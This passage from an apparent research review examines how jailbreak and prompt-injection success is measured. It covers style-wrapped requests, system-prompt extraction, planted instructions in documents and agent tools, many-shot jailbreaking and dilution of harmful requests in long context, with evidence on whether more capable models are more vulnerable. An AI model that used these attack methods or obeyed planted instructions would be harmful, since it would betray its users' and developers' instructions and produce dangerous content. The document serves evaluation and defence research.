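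Harmless requests disguised in the same way as the harmful ones can help separate misunderstanding from refusal. *SpeechJBB* (2026) used this control with nine models that accept spoken prompts, comparing speech in one language with speech that mixed two. The models answered 70.9% of the harmless prompts in one language but only 55.7% when the languages were mixed, which suggests that they understood less. That alone should have lowered the attack success rate, but it rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. If the harmful prompts were about as hard to understand as the harmless ones, mixing languages must have weakened refusal enough to outweigh the loss of understanding.

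### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison between two success rates is sound if the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and estimate them accurately (measurement validity). They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be unfair even with perfect data.

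Before comparing rates, researchers need to define what counts as success, which population of requests they are measuring, and what the attacker can do. Comparing one response with the best of 392 was incoherent, and treating harmless requests as forbidden made the measurement invalid.

An attack that gets many attempts should also at least do better than making the plain request as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each of 160 plain requests 50 times, and 83% of the requests drew at least one response that their judge counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model and requests. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless, so neither figure is a good estimate of real harm.

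ASR is a reasonable measure of how often an attacker gets something harmful from models of different capability. It is a poor measure of how well those models refuse, because it also depends on whether they understand the prompt and how good their answers are. A researcher interested in refusal might look only at the prompts each model understood, but the prompts a weak model understands are probably the easier ones, so the weak and strong models would be compared on different sets of requests.

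*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results. Changing the translated part of a request had an estimated effect on refusal of 5.3 percentage points for both Spanish and Chinese. Among requests that Gemini could correctly recover in both versions, the effect was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. In a pilot, the same restriction roughly halved an effect on unsafe responses. The study treats the restricted figures only as a check on the main results, because translation affects which requests a model understands.

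### A fair test

A fair test of whether capability makes models easier to jailbreak would compare models of several sizes from one family, with safety training that used the same examples, the same amount of training and a grader of the same quality for each. If the larger models still learned to refuse more reliably, that would be a benefit of capability itself. Repeating the experiment with weaker safety training would show how much the training mattered at each size.

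*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to holding training constant by testing a single model at different depths, stopping it after only some of its layers. In a version of Llama 3 8B, general ability and ASR rose together as the model used more layers. In Llama 2, the shallower versions were less capable than the full model but almost as easy to attack. The attack searched for token strings, so the results may not hold for disguised prompts. Stopping a model early may also remove some of the processing that leads it to refuse, so the shallower versions are imperfect substitutes for a smaller, fully trained model.

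The number of attempts per request should be the same for every model, and for the plain requests too. Reporting the ASR after one, ten and a hundred attempts would show whether the ranking of the models changes with more attempts. Testing more requests would also reduce the margin of error. With 50 requests, an ASR of 36% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, while with 500 it is about 4.

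The attacks need to suit each model, because a disguise that is too hard for a small model may be easy for a large one to detect. Evaluators could give an attacker the same budget to adapt the disguise to each model, with separate sets of requests for adapting it and for the final test. MLCommons instead tuned its attack settings on three models. Two were small, and one of those two was also among the three smaller models in the final benchmark. This may have made the smaller models look more vulnerable relative to the larger ones.

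People should check the judge on a sample of responses from every model under every attack, including plenty of refusals and confused answers. With $t$ and $f$ measured separately for each combination, researchers could correct a single-attempt ASR by calculating

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-f}{t-f}.$$

When a success rate is based on many attempts, researchers would need to check the whole procedure, because choosing the most harmful-looking of many responses gives the judge more chances to wrongly label a response as harmful.

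The test should also report understanding, refusal and answer quality separately. Harmless requests in the same disguise would show whether a model can follow the prompt, and a multiple-choice test like Bin Safi's would show whether it can identify the hidden request. The test should give refusal rates for all the disguised prompts, and again for only those that every model understood, so that the second figure compares the models on requests they all understood. Questions with known answers would measure the jailbreak tax, which is the loss in answer quality caused by the jailbreak.

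Suppose the attack success rate rose with model size. If the larger models refused just as often but understood more prompts and gave better answers, the rise would show that the smaller models had been safe because they were less able to carry out the requests. If the larger models also refused less often on prompts that all the models understood, that would be much stronger evidence that capability weakens refusal itself.

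## Whether better instruction following makes models easier to misdirect

The dispute is over whether a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the wrong ones, or learns to work out which ones count, which may be part of following instructions properly. A competent translator who finds "please reply by Friday" in a letter, for example, translates the sentence and does not reply. IFEval scores can't settle the dispute, because the test contains only instructions that are compatible with each other.

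Most of the relevant experiments concern prompt injection or milder versions of it, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

### Early correlations

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, asked eight chat models to answer questions from a search result, and planted a second, harmless question at the end of the result. They used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and told the models to ignore any instructions in the search results. Both questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell which one a model had answered. If $A$ is the model's accuracy on the user's question and $A'$ its accuracy on the planted one, their measure of how well it tells the two apart is

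$$\frac{A}{A+A'}.$$

This is 1 for a model that answers only the user's question and 0 for a model that answers only the planted one.

Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models carry out general requests, predicted robustness poorly. Zephyr 7B scored 90.6% but was the least robust of the eight models. Vicuna 33B scored slightly lower, at 89.0%, and was more robust than most of the other open models. Llama 2 70B had the highest score, 92.7%, but was no more robust than some much smaller models.

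Li and colleagues observed two kinds of failure. Some models tended to answer whatever question came last, apparently without parsing the prompt's structure. The more robust models usually identified the user's question, but could still follow planted text that told them to disregard earlier instructions. Better understanding of the prompt should fix the first failure, but it might not prevent the second.

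More capable models were also easier to misdirect on three other early benchmarks. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2025) introduced BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, web pages, tables, news articles and programming questions. The paper tested 25 models, all from 2023 or earlier. Attack success rates correlated at 0.64 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation was 0.66 for the text tasks and about zero (−0.03) for the programming task.

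Much of the overall correlation comes from two OpenAI models. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-4 and 26% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but no more than 19% on any other model. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.40, which is not quite statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.06). Attacks on GPT-4 also succeeded less often when the planted code would alter the user's files or machine than when it only gathered information. Yi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 recognized what the more damaging code was for.

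In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to make seven models reveal their hidden prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. They report a linear relationship between the models' AlpacaEval scores and how easily the models leaked these prompts, and suggest that better instruction following explains it. Three of the seven models were versions of GPT-3.5, so the relationship rests on few independent cases.

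The result also depends on whether the developer told the model to keep its prompt secret. Without that instruction, the most effective attack made GPT-4 reveal the prompt 99% of the time. Adding warnings against disclosure lowered the rate to 3% for GPT-4, but only from 95% to 90% for Llama 2 70B. A user who asks to see a prompt that nobody has called secret isn't clearly asking for anything wrong, so the test without warnings mostly measured obedience. When the developer did include warnings, GPT-4 followed them better than any other model tested.

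A model's training seems to matter as well as its ability. With warnings in place, the most effective attack worked 61% of the time on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 26% on the November 2023 version, and 57% on the January 2024 version. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had given the November models more safety training.

The last of these early benchmarks, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested agents. It gave ten models 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and combined these with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. More capable models were easier to attack, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The researchers did not find this very surprising, because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when the planted instruction had diverted them. One goal involved both booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal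 information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one part but never both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model, nevertheless offered a better balance of usefulness and security than GPT-4o.

These correlations concern general ability more than precise instruction following, and Ren and colleagues found that the two tend to rise together. Later public competitions showed only weak correlations between capability and robustness, so the early pattern may be specific to one generation of models.

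### Harmless remarks inside a document

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, December 2026) gives stronger evidence of inverse scaling. It introduces DistractionIF, a test that asks a model to perform one task on a text, such as translating it or extracting the names and dates. The texts resemble emails, meeting notes and copied web pages. Each contains three harmless remarks that look like instructions, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or a leftover request for a certain output format, drawn from a pool of more than 40 types.

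GPT-4o judges whether each response performs the task, ignores each of the three remarks, and keeps its format intact. A response passes only if it meets all five criteria, so a model that can't do the user's task fails. This makes incompetence less of an advantage than in AgentDojo, though a weak model may still benefit from not noticing a remark or being unable to act on it.

Su and colleagues presented the tests in three ways: with the task and text in one message, with the text first and the task in a later message, and with the task in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. The average pass rate across the three fell from 65.97% for Qwen3 0.6B to 37.6% for Qwen3 235B when the models answered without reasoning first. From reading the responses, Su and colleagues suggest that the larger models over-interpret the text, separating out what seems to be the real document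 and treating the remarks as requests about it, whereas the smaller models process all of the text in the same way.

The trend does not hold for all capable models. Closed frontier models generally did better than the open ones, though none was fully robust. The clear decline with size comes from the Qwen3 family alone, and its largest model also has a different architecture from most of the smaller ones.

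To explain the decline, Su and colleagues measured how predictable each model found correct and distracted responses. They used perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to a token after seeing all the earlier ones. Lower perplexity means that the model finds the text more predictable. The distracted responses were 131 bad failures by Qwen3 235B, and the correct ones came from Gemini 3 Pro. For the 0.6B model, average perplexity was 11.96 for the distracted responses and 5.33 for the correct ones, a ratio of 2.24. For the 32B model, the figures were 3.69 and 2.85, and the ratio had shrunk to 1.30. Su and colleagues call this ratio the robustness margin and argue that its erosion drives the inverse scaling.

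That explanation is doubtful. The distracted responses may be more predictable to larger Qwen3 models simply because another large Qwen3 model wrote them. The margin is also a ratio per token, so it compounds over the length of a response. Even at a ratio of 1.30, if both responses were 100 tokens long, the model would assign the correct one about 250 billion times the probability of the distracted one. The 32B model's own responses had an average perplexity of only 1.80, so neither the correct nor the distracted responses were much like what it would normally write.

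To try to fix the problem, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 2,000 further examples, using reinforcement learning that rewarded each response for the share of the five criteria it met. The pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% with the task and text in one message, from 63.4% to 66.3% with the task in a later message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% with the task in the system prompt. After training, the average across the three arrangements was about 69%, higher than the 0.6B model's. The model's IFEval score rose only from 82.1% to 83.0%.

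The 8B model therefore became much harder to distract without losing any of its ability to follow ordinary instructions. This suggests that the tendency to follow stray remarks comes from how developers train models and is not an unavoidable part of instruction following. The robustness margin rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, which is another reason to doubt that the margin explains much.

DistractionIF measures distraction rather than harm, since a model that follows a stray request to use a different format breaks no safety rule, and the user might want the change. The results show that some larger models are worse at separating instructions from the text they are working on, but they don't show that these models are more willing to help with something harmful.

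### Ranking instructions by source

If models do not reliably learn which instructions to follow, developers can try to teach them. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The current version puts the system message first, then the developer who builds an application on the model, then the user, and finally text returned by tools, such as web pages and files.

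Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a procedure for narrowing down the acceptable responses. It starts with everything the model could say, $R_0$, and goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If $S_i$ stands for the responses that obey source $i$, those still acceptable after that source are

$$R_i=\begin{cases}R_{i-1}\cap S_i & \text{when the two sets overlap,}\\ R_{i-1} & \text{when they do not.}\end{cases}$$

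A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranking one. For example, if the developer requires answers in English, the model should follow a user's request for a short answer but not a request for an answer in French.

Models that follow compatible instructions well can still rank conflicting ones badly. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study by the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations. When no instructions conflicted, the average success rate was 96.6% in tests of system instructions and 98.3% in tests with tools. When instructions conflicted, models followed the higher-ranking one in 32.9% to 97.8% of tests, depending on the configuration. The tests without conflict were easy, so they may miss some differences in skill, but most of this range must come from how the models handle conflict.

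Guo and colleagues built training tasks to teach the hierarchy. Each task gives a target model a simple high-ranking instruction, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model then writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the target break that instruction, and revises the message after testing it on the target. The instructions are simple enough that a short program can check whether the target followed them, so the reward depends mainly on how the target handles the conflict. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing these counts as a failure.

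The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The table compares the model before and after training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kept to the higher-ranking instruction, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Human attackers succeeded, share of tasks | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Handled harmless look-alikes correctly, tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
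| Handled harmless look-alikes correctly, separate test | 91% | 90% |
| Preferred to OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers could keep revising their prompts and earned bonuses for success. They made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 versus 33) but succeeded less often. Training did not make the model refuse more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, although its answers in ordinary chat became somewhat less appealing.

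Training without the harmless look-alikes raised average robustness slightly, to 95.7%, but lowered the average score for avoiding unnecessary refusals from 95.0% to 83.1% and a helpfulness score on safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model can therefore appear better at ranking instructions partly because it refuses more often.

Training on simple rules also improved safety. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, the trained model remained about as helpful as GPT-5 Mini and behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5 Mini. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, the trained model's robustness rose from 44% to 100% without any change to the system message.

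### When the user is the attacker

The instruction hierarchy is well suited to defending against prompt injection, because the model can ignore a planted instruction without deciding whether it is harmful. In a jailbreak, the instruction comes from the user, whom the model is normally supposed to obey, so the hierarchy helps only if a higher-ranking instruction forbids the request and the model recognizes the conflict.

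A disguised prompt is meant to keep the model from recognizing that a request conflicts with its safety policy. If a harmful request looks like a formatting job, the model may detect no conflict and follow the user's instruction, as the instruction hierarchy requires when instructions are compatible. A model could apply the hierarchy perfectly and still fail because it misjudged what the user was asking for.

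The safety gain that Guo and colleagues report is consistent with this limit, because it relied on a safety policy in the system message. They left jailbreaks out of the training tasks, since a program can't reliably judge whether an answer is harmful. Their safety test used difficult conversations typical of real use, not prompts that attackers had disguised and refined. It shows that the model became better at applying a stated policy, but not how well it would recognize a disguised harmful request.

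Models often follow the system message over the user when the two openly conflict. McCauley and colleagues found that models followed system instructions in an average of 84.6% of conflicts with users, but followed the user's instructions in only 69.6% of conflicts with text from tools. When users asked directly for something the system message prohibited, wording the rule more forcefully raised compliance with it from 78.3% to 93.2%. Jailbreaks therefore probably succeed more because models fail to recognize the conflict than because they don't know whose instructions take priority.

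In the tests with tools, models also resisted some planted instructions much better than others. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but ignored an instruction to change the language of the answer only 45.9% of the time. One possible reason is that models judge planted instructions partly by whether they look harmful, not only by where they come from. If so, making an instruction look harmless would remove one of the cues they rely on. But the tests also differ in other ways. For example, closing a ticket requires an extra action.

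*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses models' written reasoning to trace where such failures begin. A model may overlook an instruction, resolve a conflict between instructions wrongly, or reach the right decision and then give an answer that violates it. In safety tests, Qwen3.6 35B mostly resolved conflicts wrongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal an access code, then revealed the code in its answer.

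Models can often recognize conflicts between instructions even when they fail to act on them. When Kariyappa and Suh asked Gemma 4 31B only to look for conflicts, it detected them almost perfectly, even in a setting where it had entirely stopped following the right instruction. Asking a model to review its draft for violations can make use of this ability. With GPT-5.3, this kind of monitoring reduced violations by up to 86% against fixed attacks, but by only 45% against attacks that adapted to it. These conflicts were mostly explicit, and a monitor would have less to detect in a well-disguised request.

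### Requests for a style or format

Even an undisguised harmful request usually includes a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, such as asking for a list. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested whether these instructions make models more likely to comply in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They took 2,134 requests from seven collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and made a second version of each that kept only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 had a higher attack success rate with the original wording.

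Some of the difference may instead arise because a bare subject does not clearly ask for anything, so a model can respond with a definition or a warning. This is less likely to explain the whole difference, because Xiao and colleagues report that the effect also appeared in a separate experiment in which they added styles to the requests.

The size of the effect did not correlate significantly with model size or release date, as one would expect it to if more capable models were more easily swayed by instructions about form. It did correlate with how much attention a model gave to the style words compared with the harmful ones (rank correlation 0.46). For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the styles that made jailbreaks succeed were also more common in the instruction-tuning data. Models may therefore learn to associate familiar forms of request with compliance, which would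 be a case of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

Xiao and colleagues tested this by training models on harmless requests in a single style. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 such requests, then measured its ASR on harmful requests in the same style. They also measured how often a judge preferred its answers to harmless requests in that style over GPT-4o's. They then repeated the training with 50 safety examples in the same style. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points.

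| Style | ASR, no safety examples | Win rate, no safety examples | ASR, 50 safety examples | Win rate, 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | +8.6 | −3.6 | +7.0 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.8 | −1.5 | +16.6 |
| News story | +34.2 | +7.5 | −8.2 | +7.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +19.7 | −8.6 | +16.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | +2.1 | −34.0 | +3.7 |
| Code | +36.0 | +2.0 | −8.4 | +2.6 |

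The model improved at every style by similar amounts with or without safety examples, but it became much easier to jailbreak in each style without them, while its ASR fell with them. Learning to follow a kind of instruction does not by itself seem to make a model more vulnerable to harmful requests of that kind. The danger comes from training on a style using only requests the model should answer. The results for code support this, since the ASR rose by 36 points although the model's skill barely improved.

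This is close to a causal test of instruction following, but it does not isolate that skill, because further training on harmless data can weaken refusals in general. Xiao and colleagues saw the attack success rate (ASR) rise somewhat regardless of style. Also, win rates measure the overall quality of answers, not how precisely the model meets the constraints in a prompt.

None of these studies changes instruction following alone and then measures jailbreaks. The comparison of Tulu 3 versions by Ehghaghi and colleagues comes fairly close. Template attacks succeeded more often after the final training stage, which rewarded answers that met precise constraints. But that stage also trained the model in mathematics and may have done little to reinforce refusals. To separate these effects, researchers could train copies of one model to different levels of instruction following while giving each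 the same safety examples throughout. If the copies refused plain harmful requests equally often and could all carry out the same disguised tasks, a higher ASR in the better instruction followers would be good evidence that instruction following itself makes a model easier to misdirect.

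## Whether long prompts weaken refusal

A larger context window makes a model useful for more tasks, but it also lets attackers write longer prompts. An attacker could fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which the model might then imitate. Length might also weaken refusal without such examples, because a harmful request has less influence on the answer when it is a tiny part of the prompt. Experiments support both ideas, but their results differ on how much of the effect comes from length itself.

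### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added another harmful question. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

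Counting successes reveals little while harmful replies are still rare, so the researchers also measured how improbable the model found a particular harmful reply. If $P_n$ is the probability of that reply after $n$ examples, its average improbability follows a power law:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln P_n]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

Here $C$ sets how improbable the reply is when there are few examples, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples make it more likely. $K$ is the floor that the improbability approaches. If $K$ is zero, plotting the log of the improbability against the log of $n$ gives a straight line, where $C$ sets the line's height and $\alpha$ sets its slope.

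For example, a hypothetical model that can give a harmful one-word answer might have $K=0$, $C=8$ and $\alpha=0.5$. After one example, the improbability is 8, so the model gives the answer with probability $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%. After 16 examples, the improbability is $8/\sqrt{16}=2$ and the probability is $e^{-2}$, or 14%. The table shows how this changes with a different $C$ or $\alpha$.

| Examples in the prompt | $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $C=8$, $\alpha=0.75$ | $C=16$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $C=8$, $\alpha=0.1$ |
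|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 37% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 70% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 88% | 37% | 1% |

Doubling $C$ makes the harmful answer far less likely in short prompts, but an attacker can cancel the change by using four times as many examples. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 keeps the probability at about 1% even with 256 examples. A defence that only raises $C$ therefore gets weaker as context windows grow, but one that lowers $\alpha$ can remain effective.

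Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, which suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, a model that learns faster from examples should also pick up harmful behaviour faster. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a higher $\alpha$ and to need fewer examples for the same chance of success.

This is some of the best evidence that greater capability can make a model more vulnerable. Comparing models within one family removes much of the difference in safety training between developers, and the comparison concerns the same ability that the attack uses. But it covers only one family, from 2023, and the researchers conclude only that larger models might be more susceptible.

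### Defences against harmful examples

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised $C$ but did not lower $\alpha$. The result was the same when they trained models on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples and tested them with up to 30. The higher $C$ might be enough to protect a model with a small context window. But combining the examples with another jailbreak could lower $C$ again, so an attacker would need fewer examples.

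Adding a warning about jailbreaks to the prompt worked much better. In a test with 205 examples, the warning cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead lowered it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet tested whether the warning would make the model worse at harmless tasks.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training aimed at long prompts neutralized attacks with as many as 256 examples. The protection seems to have been incomplete for the smaller models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B still gave many inappropriate replies after 48 examples.

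They trained the model further on about 4,000 items, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by a proper reply. The table shows the share of replies to the longest prompts tested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. Those prompts held 28 examples for the third set of requests and 48 for the others.

| Requests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, same source as the training data | 56% | 98% |
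| Harmful, second source | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful, third source | 79% | 96% |
| Attempts to draw out insults | 4% | 100% |

The training also flattened the curve for insults, changing the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made an insult more likely. The slope also became flat or slightly positive for the second and third sets of harmful requests, neither of which was in the training data. For the first set it remained negative, at −0.011, so longer prompts still weakened the protection.

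Anil and colleagues had worried that blocking the attack might damage in-context learning in general. In this study, the trained model learned a new number task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. But in long, ordinary conversations, judges preferred the original model's replies somewhat more often than the trained model's.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded where the earlier attempt had failed because it included attacks in varied formats. The number of examples in the test prompts may matter as much. They trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful examples and tested with no more than 48, while Anil and colleagues tested with three times as many examples as they had trained on. A curve that is flat within the training range could start to fall beyond it.

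Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks using the first set of requests would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They say this is roughly four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on prompts of 128,000 tokens, so an attack of the estimated length would fit easily in the model's context window.

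### Whether the examples need to be harmful

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran those longer tests in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They gave Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models 50 clearly harmful requests, each preceded by harmful questions with answers, harmless questions with answers, continuous prose or meaningless filler. They also varied the number of examples while keeping the total length the same.

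Attack success correlated more strongly with prompt length than with the number of examples. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they worked better. Meaningless text also worked as well as harmful examples or better on those models, and the larger models were more vulnerable to it. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main cause of the attacks' success and that content matters little.

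Imitation of harmful behaviour can't explain these results, since harmless examples contain none. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model instead learns a general tendency to answer whatever comes next. Safety training is another possible explanation. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, as one would expect from imitation. The instruction-tuned version resisted the harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to the harmless ones.

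Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, so a series of harmful examples may now make the model more likely to refuse. If so, harmless examples do well by comparison partly because harmful ones have become less effective. The finding would then show a gap in that training, and in-context learning could still explain much of how the original attack worked.

A more serious weakness of the claim about length is that the effect varied with the instruction that began each prompt. Kim and colleagues tried one ordinary instruction and two hostile ones, written to push the model into complying. Under the hostile instructions, jailbreak success peaked early, fell as the prompt grew, then rose again near the maximum length. Under the ordinary instruction, models mostly resisted, and the main change was a rise in success near the maximum length.

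The comparisons between harmful, harmless and meaningless text all used a hostile instruction, so they show that added text can make an existing jailbreak more effective, but not that it can overcome refusal without one. With question-and-answer examples, the early peak came at 512 to 1,024 tokens, or a page or two, which is not a long prompt. The late rise under the ordinary instruction is better evidence that length itself matters, but it appears only in very long prompts.

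### Harmless text on the same subject

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of long, harmless text that contained no harmful examples or hostile instruction. They surrounded 80 HarmBench requests with text on the same subject that did not contain the answer, and compared the results with those for the requests alone.

| Target model | Request alone, ASR | With long related text, ASR |
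|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

The increase for Gemini is about five requests and could be due to chance. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer but didn't give more harmful answers. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the longer text making the model worse at the task it had agreed to do.

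Moving the request within a text of fixed length also changed how often models refused and how often the attack succeeded. In some positions, Qwen refused least but also gave the fewest harmful answers, apparently because it overlooked the request. The researchers suggest that software for working with long documents could reduce the risk by controlling where the user's request appears.

A many-shot attack, run for comparison, succeeded on 45% of the requests with Llama 3.1 8B, less than the harmless text did. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded on 50%, compared with 29% for the harmless text. The harmful examples made the attack more effective on Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that length is what matters.

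In Shah and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated text had much less effect than related text. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that even meaningless text worked on Llama models. The most important difference is probably that Kim and colleagues' prompts included a hostile instruction and Shah and colleagues' did not. That instruction was already pushing the model to comply, so the added text only had to weaken the refusal a little further.

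Length is a less convincing explanation. Kim and colleagues tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, but with ordinary prose, the early peak in success came at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Shah and colleagues used 20,000 tokens in their experiments on position. The kind of text may matter more, since their unrelated text was web page code, which may be easier for a model to ignore than prose or a list of questions and answers.

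Shah and colleagues suggest that a model largely ignores unrelated text but spreads its attention over related text, leaving less for the harmful request. But related text could also work as a disguise. A request that arrives with a document on the same subject, even a short one, looks like an ordinary question about that document. The effect would then come from how the request looks and only partly from the length of the prompt.

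### Separating relevance from length

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more ordinary long-document tasks. Its 1,543 test cases pair a risky request with documents from the internet, averaging 5,424 words. The tasks include summarizing, rewriting text, generating ideas and answering questions. Of the 16 models tested, only two, both from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 series, had a safety rate above 55%.

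Those rates look worse than they are, because each case came in two versions, with the request before or after the documents, and a model passed only if it responded safely to both. When Lu and colleagues tested the requests alone, one safe response was enough. If a model responds safely to a share $s$ of the requests alone, and the documents make no difference, it should pass both versions at least $s^2$ of the time, the minimum shown in the last column of the table. It would pass more often if the same requests tended to draw unsafe responses in both versions.

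| Model | Safe, request alone | Safe, with documents | Minimum if documents had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 37.1% | 41.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

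All eight models fall below the minimum, so the documents did make their responses less safe. But the shortfall is about five points or less for Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and the stricter scoring could account for most of their drop. The two smallest open models have by far the largest shortfalls, around 40 points.

The small Qwen and Llama models were safer than the large ones when given the request alone, but the large ones were safer when the prompt also included documents. This suggests that greater capability makes models safer, at least when the documents are ordinary. In contrast, Anil and colleagues found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from examples faster. A long prompt can exploit a model's skill at learning from examples, which would increase with capability, or its difficulty in keeping track of a long text, which would decrease. The closed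 models fit the pattern less well, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet were about equally safe with documents.

Lu and colleagues then tested the effects of relevance and length separately on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models. With length held constant, all four were least safe when the added text was relevant to the request. Random words had a similar effect to unrelated documents. Relevance made more difference for the GPT-4o models than for the Llama models, on which any added text had much the same effect.

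To vary length, the researchers cut documents down to their most relevant paragraphs and added the rest back in stages. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words but changed little after that. For the GPT-4o models, the presence of a relevant document seems to have mattered, rather than its length, which fits the idea that the document works as a disguise. The Llama results, which involved no hostile instruction, suggest that length also has an effect of its own.

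The benchmark covers more than most jailbreak tests, including biased opinions and sensitive topics such as politics and religion. Models did particularly badly on the sensitive topics, so a low safety rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model would give dangerous technical help. Lu and colleagues' automated judge agreed with human labels on 92% of a test set. That is good for responses that depend on long documents, but small differences in safety rates could still come from judging errors.

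### Dilution in safety filters

Tests of safety filters most clearly separate the effect of length from that of dilution. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed harmful passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 filter configurations on inputs from 256 to 32,768 words. As a control, the paper repeated the harmful passage to fill the whole input, so the text grew longer but the harmful share stayed the same.

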